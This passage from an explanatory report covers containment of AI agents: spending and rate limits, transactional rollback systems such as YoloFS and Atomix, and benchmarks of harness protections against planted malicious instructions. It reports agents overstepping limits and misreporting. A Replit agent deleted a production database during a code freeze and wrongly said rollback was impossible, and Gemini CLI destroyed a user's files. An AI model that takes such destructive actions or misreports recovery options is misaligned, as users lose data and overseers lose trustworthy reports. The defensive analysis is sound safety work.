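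| Limits on steps and rate | The number of actions in a task or an hour | No single action does serious damage |
| Staged release | The number of people a failure reaches at first | The failure appears during the early stage, and somebody notices |
| A stop that works from outside the agent | How long the failure continues | Somebody notices in time, and nothing the agent started keeps running |

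Each assumption can fail in ordinary use. A company might release a billing agent to 1% of its customers for a week and find no problems, because the agent makes mistakes only when it closes the accounts at the end of the month. An operator might stop an agent but forget to cancel a job the agent had scheduled for the next morning.

A rate limit and a reliable way to stop the agent work better together. If an agent can send no more than 30 messages in any hour, and staff always stop it within two hours of the first wrong message, it can send at most 60 wrong messages. It might send thousands in that time if there were no rate limit, while a rate limit without a reliable stop would only slow the damage.

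### A spending limit worked through

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to $1,000 a day, and an employee reviews the payments every 24 hours. The agent can lose at most $1,000 through these payments between reviews. That limit holds whether an attacker planted an instruction, the agent misread an invoice, or something happened that nobody has thought of. A detector cannot guarantee a similar limit, because its miss rate on new kinds of failure is unknown.

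The figure of $1,000 depends on several details:

- The limit has to cover any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight and the review is at noon, the agent could pay out $1,000 before midnight and another $1,000 after it.
- Agents that share a task need a shared limit. Ten agents with separate limits could lose $10,000 a day.
- The reviewer has to recognise a wrong payment and stop the agent. If the reviewer misses the problem for a week, the loss could reach $7,000.
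- The software that enforces the limit has to count payments whose outcome is uncertain.

Retinraj (2026) points out in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* that when a payment request times out, the payment may have failed, gone through, or still be in progress, so an agent that retries may pay twice. Payment providers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique key and ignoring a second request with the same key. In Retinraj's simulations, this worked if the provider reserved the key as soon as the first request arrived, but both payments could go through if the provider checked only for completed payments. A cautious spending limit therefore counts a timed-out payment as spent until the provider confirms that it failed.

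The spending limit also does not cover losses through other channels. If the same agent emails the company's customer list to a stranger, the day's spending stays at zero. The company could add a limit of 50 customer records a day, which would cap how many people a leak affects but not the harm to each of them. A single record might also contain a password that gives access to many other records.

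### Trying an action before making it permanent

Developers can make a loss reversible instead of limiting its size. Databases have long done this with transactions, which group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task. The changes become permanent only if the task meets its stated conditions. Otherwise the system rolls them back or offsets them with further actions.

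*Cordon* (2026) explains that checking early can prevent harm but leaves little behaviour to examine, and that waiting for more evidence risks an irreversible effect. A check just before the commit can cover the results of the whole task while the system can still discard them.

YoloFS, the system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, does this for files:

1. The agent runs its commands as usual, but YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the real files untouched.
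2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them. The agent cannot do either.

Unlike CAPER, which has a model judge each command, YoloFS leaves the final decision to the user.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command, such as one that formats code, also deleted or overwrote files. The real files stayed intact in all 11. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. It accepted the changes in the other three. In one of these, a deployment script deleted the source folder, and the agent treated this as normal for a deployment.

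The user could still have rejected those three sets of changes, but the experiment did not test whether real users would. Some would probably approve them, given how often people approve dangerous commands. The projects also contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

YoloFS added little overhead. Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of permission requests per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. Read and write speeds stayed within about 2% of those of an ordinary filesystem. In a larger test based on work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

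*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends transactions to tools that act outside the computer. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the bookings go ahead immediately because the agent can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. It holds the email until the whole transaction is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

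In one test, Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. By the rule of three, the true leak rate could still be as high as 0.6%. In another test, the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail during retail tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving partial or duplicate changes behind, compared with 0% to 7% for most alternatives. A method that restores a checkpoint and replays the work did about as well, at 53%, but it cannot undo a sent email. Atomix added only microseconds to each call.

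Atomix does not check whether an email should be sent, so a well-formed transaction that does the wrong thing will commit unless the developer adds such a check.

### Effects that a rollback cannot reverse

*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. Clearing an unsent draft is reversible. A mistaken notification is compensatable, because the agent can send a second message cancelling it, although people may already have acted on the first. A completed financial settlement is irreversible, because returning the money would be a new payment that depends on the recipient's cooperation.

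The command alone is a poor guide to what a rollback can achieve. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences, since restoring a file does not retract a release that already contains it. *Parallax* (2026) promises reversible execution only for systems the operator controls, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside them.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

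- The system has a complete record of the earlier state.
- The user or agent can restore it without needing anyone else's permission.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

In one classification of 536 tools that agents can use, 333 (62.1%) only read information. Of the 203 that can change something, 31 (15%) were labelled exactly restorable and 18 (9%) compensable. Another 115 (57%) were placed in the highest class, which covers irreversible effects such as disclosure to outsiders, and the remaining 39 (19%) in the class just below it.

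These shares are rough. They count tools, not how often agents use them, and the labels are drafts based on each tool's broadest effect. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the drafts. He rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than their draft labels indicated and six as easier, so the drafts may overstate how easily the tools' effects can be reversed.

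Files are easier to restore than most things an agent can damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, overwriting and deletion made up 83% of the harmful operations in reported incidents and demonstrated attacks, and leaked secrets made up the other 17%. Among the reports that gave enough information to tell, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable. YoloFS could in principle undo overwriting and deletion. It cannot undo a leak, so it asks the user before an agent reads files in sensitive places.

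A rollback can also cause damage. If an agent edits a document, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and the user restores the version from before the agent's edit, the colleague's paragraph is lost. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with files and databases. A method that merged the versions kept both sets of edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

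### Evidence on whether the bounds hold

A limit on the damage an agent can do depends on the software that enforces it. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the protections built into six coding agents that all used the same underlying model. They wrote 23 legitimate tasks, planted malicious instructions or resources in the agents' environments, and compared runs with each protection on and off.

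| Protection | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Task checks passed without it | Task checks passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Restriction to permitted file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Approval by a second model | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |

Each protection was tested on its own tasks, so the rows do not show which is best. Network isolation and read-only mode were almost completely effective, but agents completed much less work under them. Nearly all of the lost work needed the blocked ability. With network isolation, for example, the agents passed 162 fewer task checks, and 161 of those required a network connection.

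The effect of path restriction varied widely between products, so the average is misleading. Of the four products that allowed a comparison, the restriction stopped every attack in two, but at least 90% of the attacks still succeeded in the other two. An operator who relies on a setting called "path restriction" therefore needs to test what it restricts in that product.

Many protections are also off by default. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 implementations of ten security mechanisms across 40 coding agents, and users had to turn on 109 of them. One of the ten mechanisms, automatic approval, weakens security when it is on. The researchers could not determine the status of about half of the mechanisms in closed-source products.

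Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much a stricter set of bounds hinders agents. They ran 12 models on 89 programming tasks, first with full access and then under a policy that limited the agents to 205 approved internet domains, let them write only to a few folders, and denied them administrator rights. The operating system enforced the policy from outside the agent, and tests before each run confirmed that the restrictions worked.

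Under the policy, every model's success rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The model whose success rate fell least had the largest increase in cost. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. Most of the remaining loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Success barely changed on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. An operator can therefore estimate much of the drop in success in advance by testing known solutions under the policy.

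Davidovich and colleagues' results show how often agents run into a boundary during ordinary tasks, though they did not measure how well the policy resists attacks. Under the strict policy, about a third of the runs they could fully check met at least one block, and runs that met a network block recorded an average of 10.5 such blocks. Agents rarely gave up on tasks that remained possible, and the share of those runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%.

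A correctly enforced rule blocks a forbidden action every time the agent tries it, but repeated attempts give the agent more chances to find a mistake in the enforcement.

### Why layers fail together

Isolation also depends on foresight, because engineers can close only the ways out they know about, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Allowing only a short list of connections reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because each allowed connection leads to software that may contain an unknown flaw.

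The usual reply is to add independent layers, so that a mistake in one does not decide the outcome. Suppose each of two layers fails to stop 5% of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

of cases. A third layer of the same quality would lower this to about 0.01%.

Suppose that each layer still fails 5% of the time, but in 1% of cases a common cause disables all of them at once. Two layers then fail together in about 1.2% of cases, nearly five times as often as they would if they failed independently. Adding a third layer lowers the figure only to about 1.0%. When a common cause accounts for most joint failures, removing it helps far more than adding another layer.

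Agents' safeguards can share causes of failure in several ways:

- **Shared access.** Many programmers rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project, to undo an agent's mistakes. Git normally keeps this history in an ordinary folder inside the project, so an agent that can delete the project can delete the history too.
- **Shared decisions.** Some coding agents respond to a failed command in the sandbox by asking the user to run it outside. A tired user who clicks "allow" then removes both the isolation and the human review.
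- **Shared labels.** Atomix uses one label to decide whether to hold an action back and whether it can reverse the action later. If a developer wrongly labels an email as reversible, Atomix sends it immediately and cannot recall it.
- **Shared foundations.** The three restrictions that Davidovich and colleagues tested cover different things, but one operating system enforces them all. A serious flaw in its core could defeat all three.

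Looking for shared causes of failure also takes foresight, but of an easier kind. An operator can list the credentials, people, machines and settings that each layer depends on and look for any that more than one layer shares, without predicting how an agent will fail.

Recovery must also be independent of the agent. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder and did not notice that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it still believed the folder existed and looked for the files there, so it could not recover them.

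In another case, an agent from Replit deleted a user's production database during a code freeze and told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered his data. Vanlightly recommends keeping recovery tools outside the agent, including backups it can read but not change.
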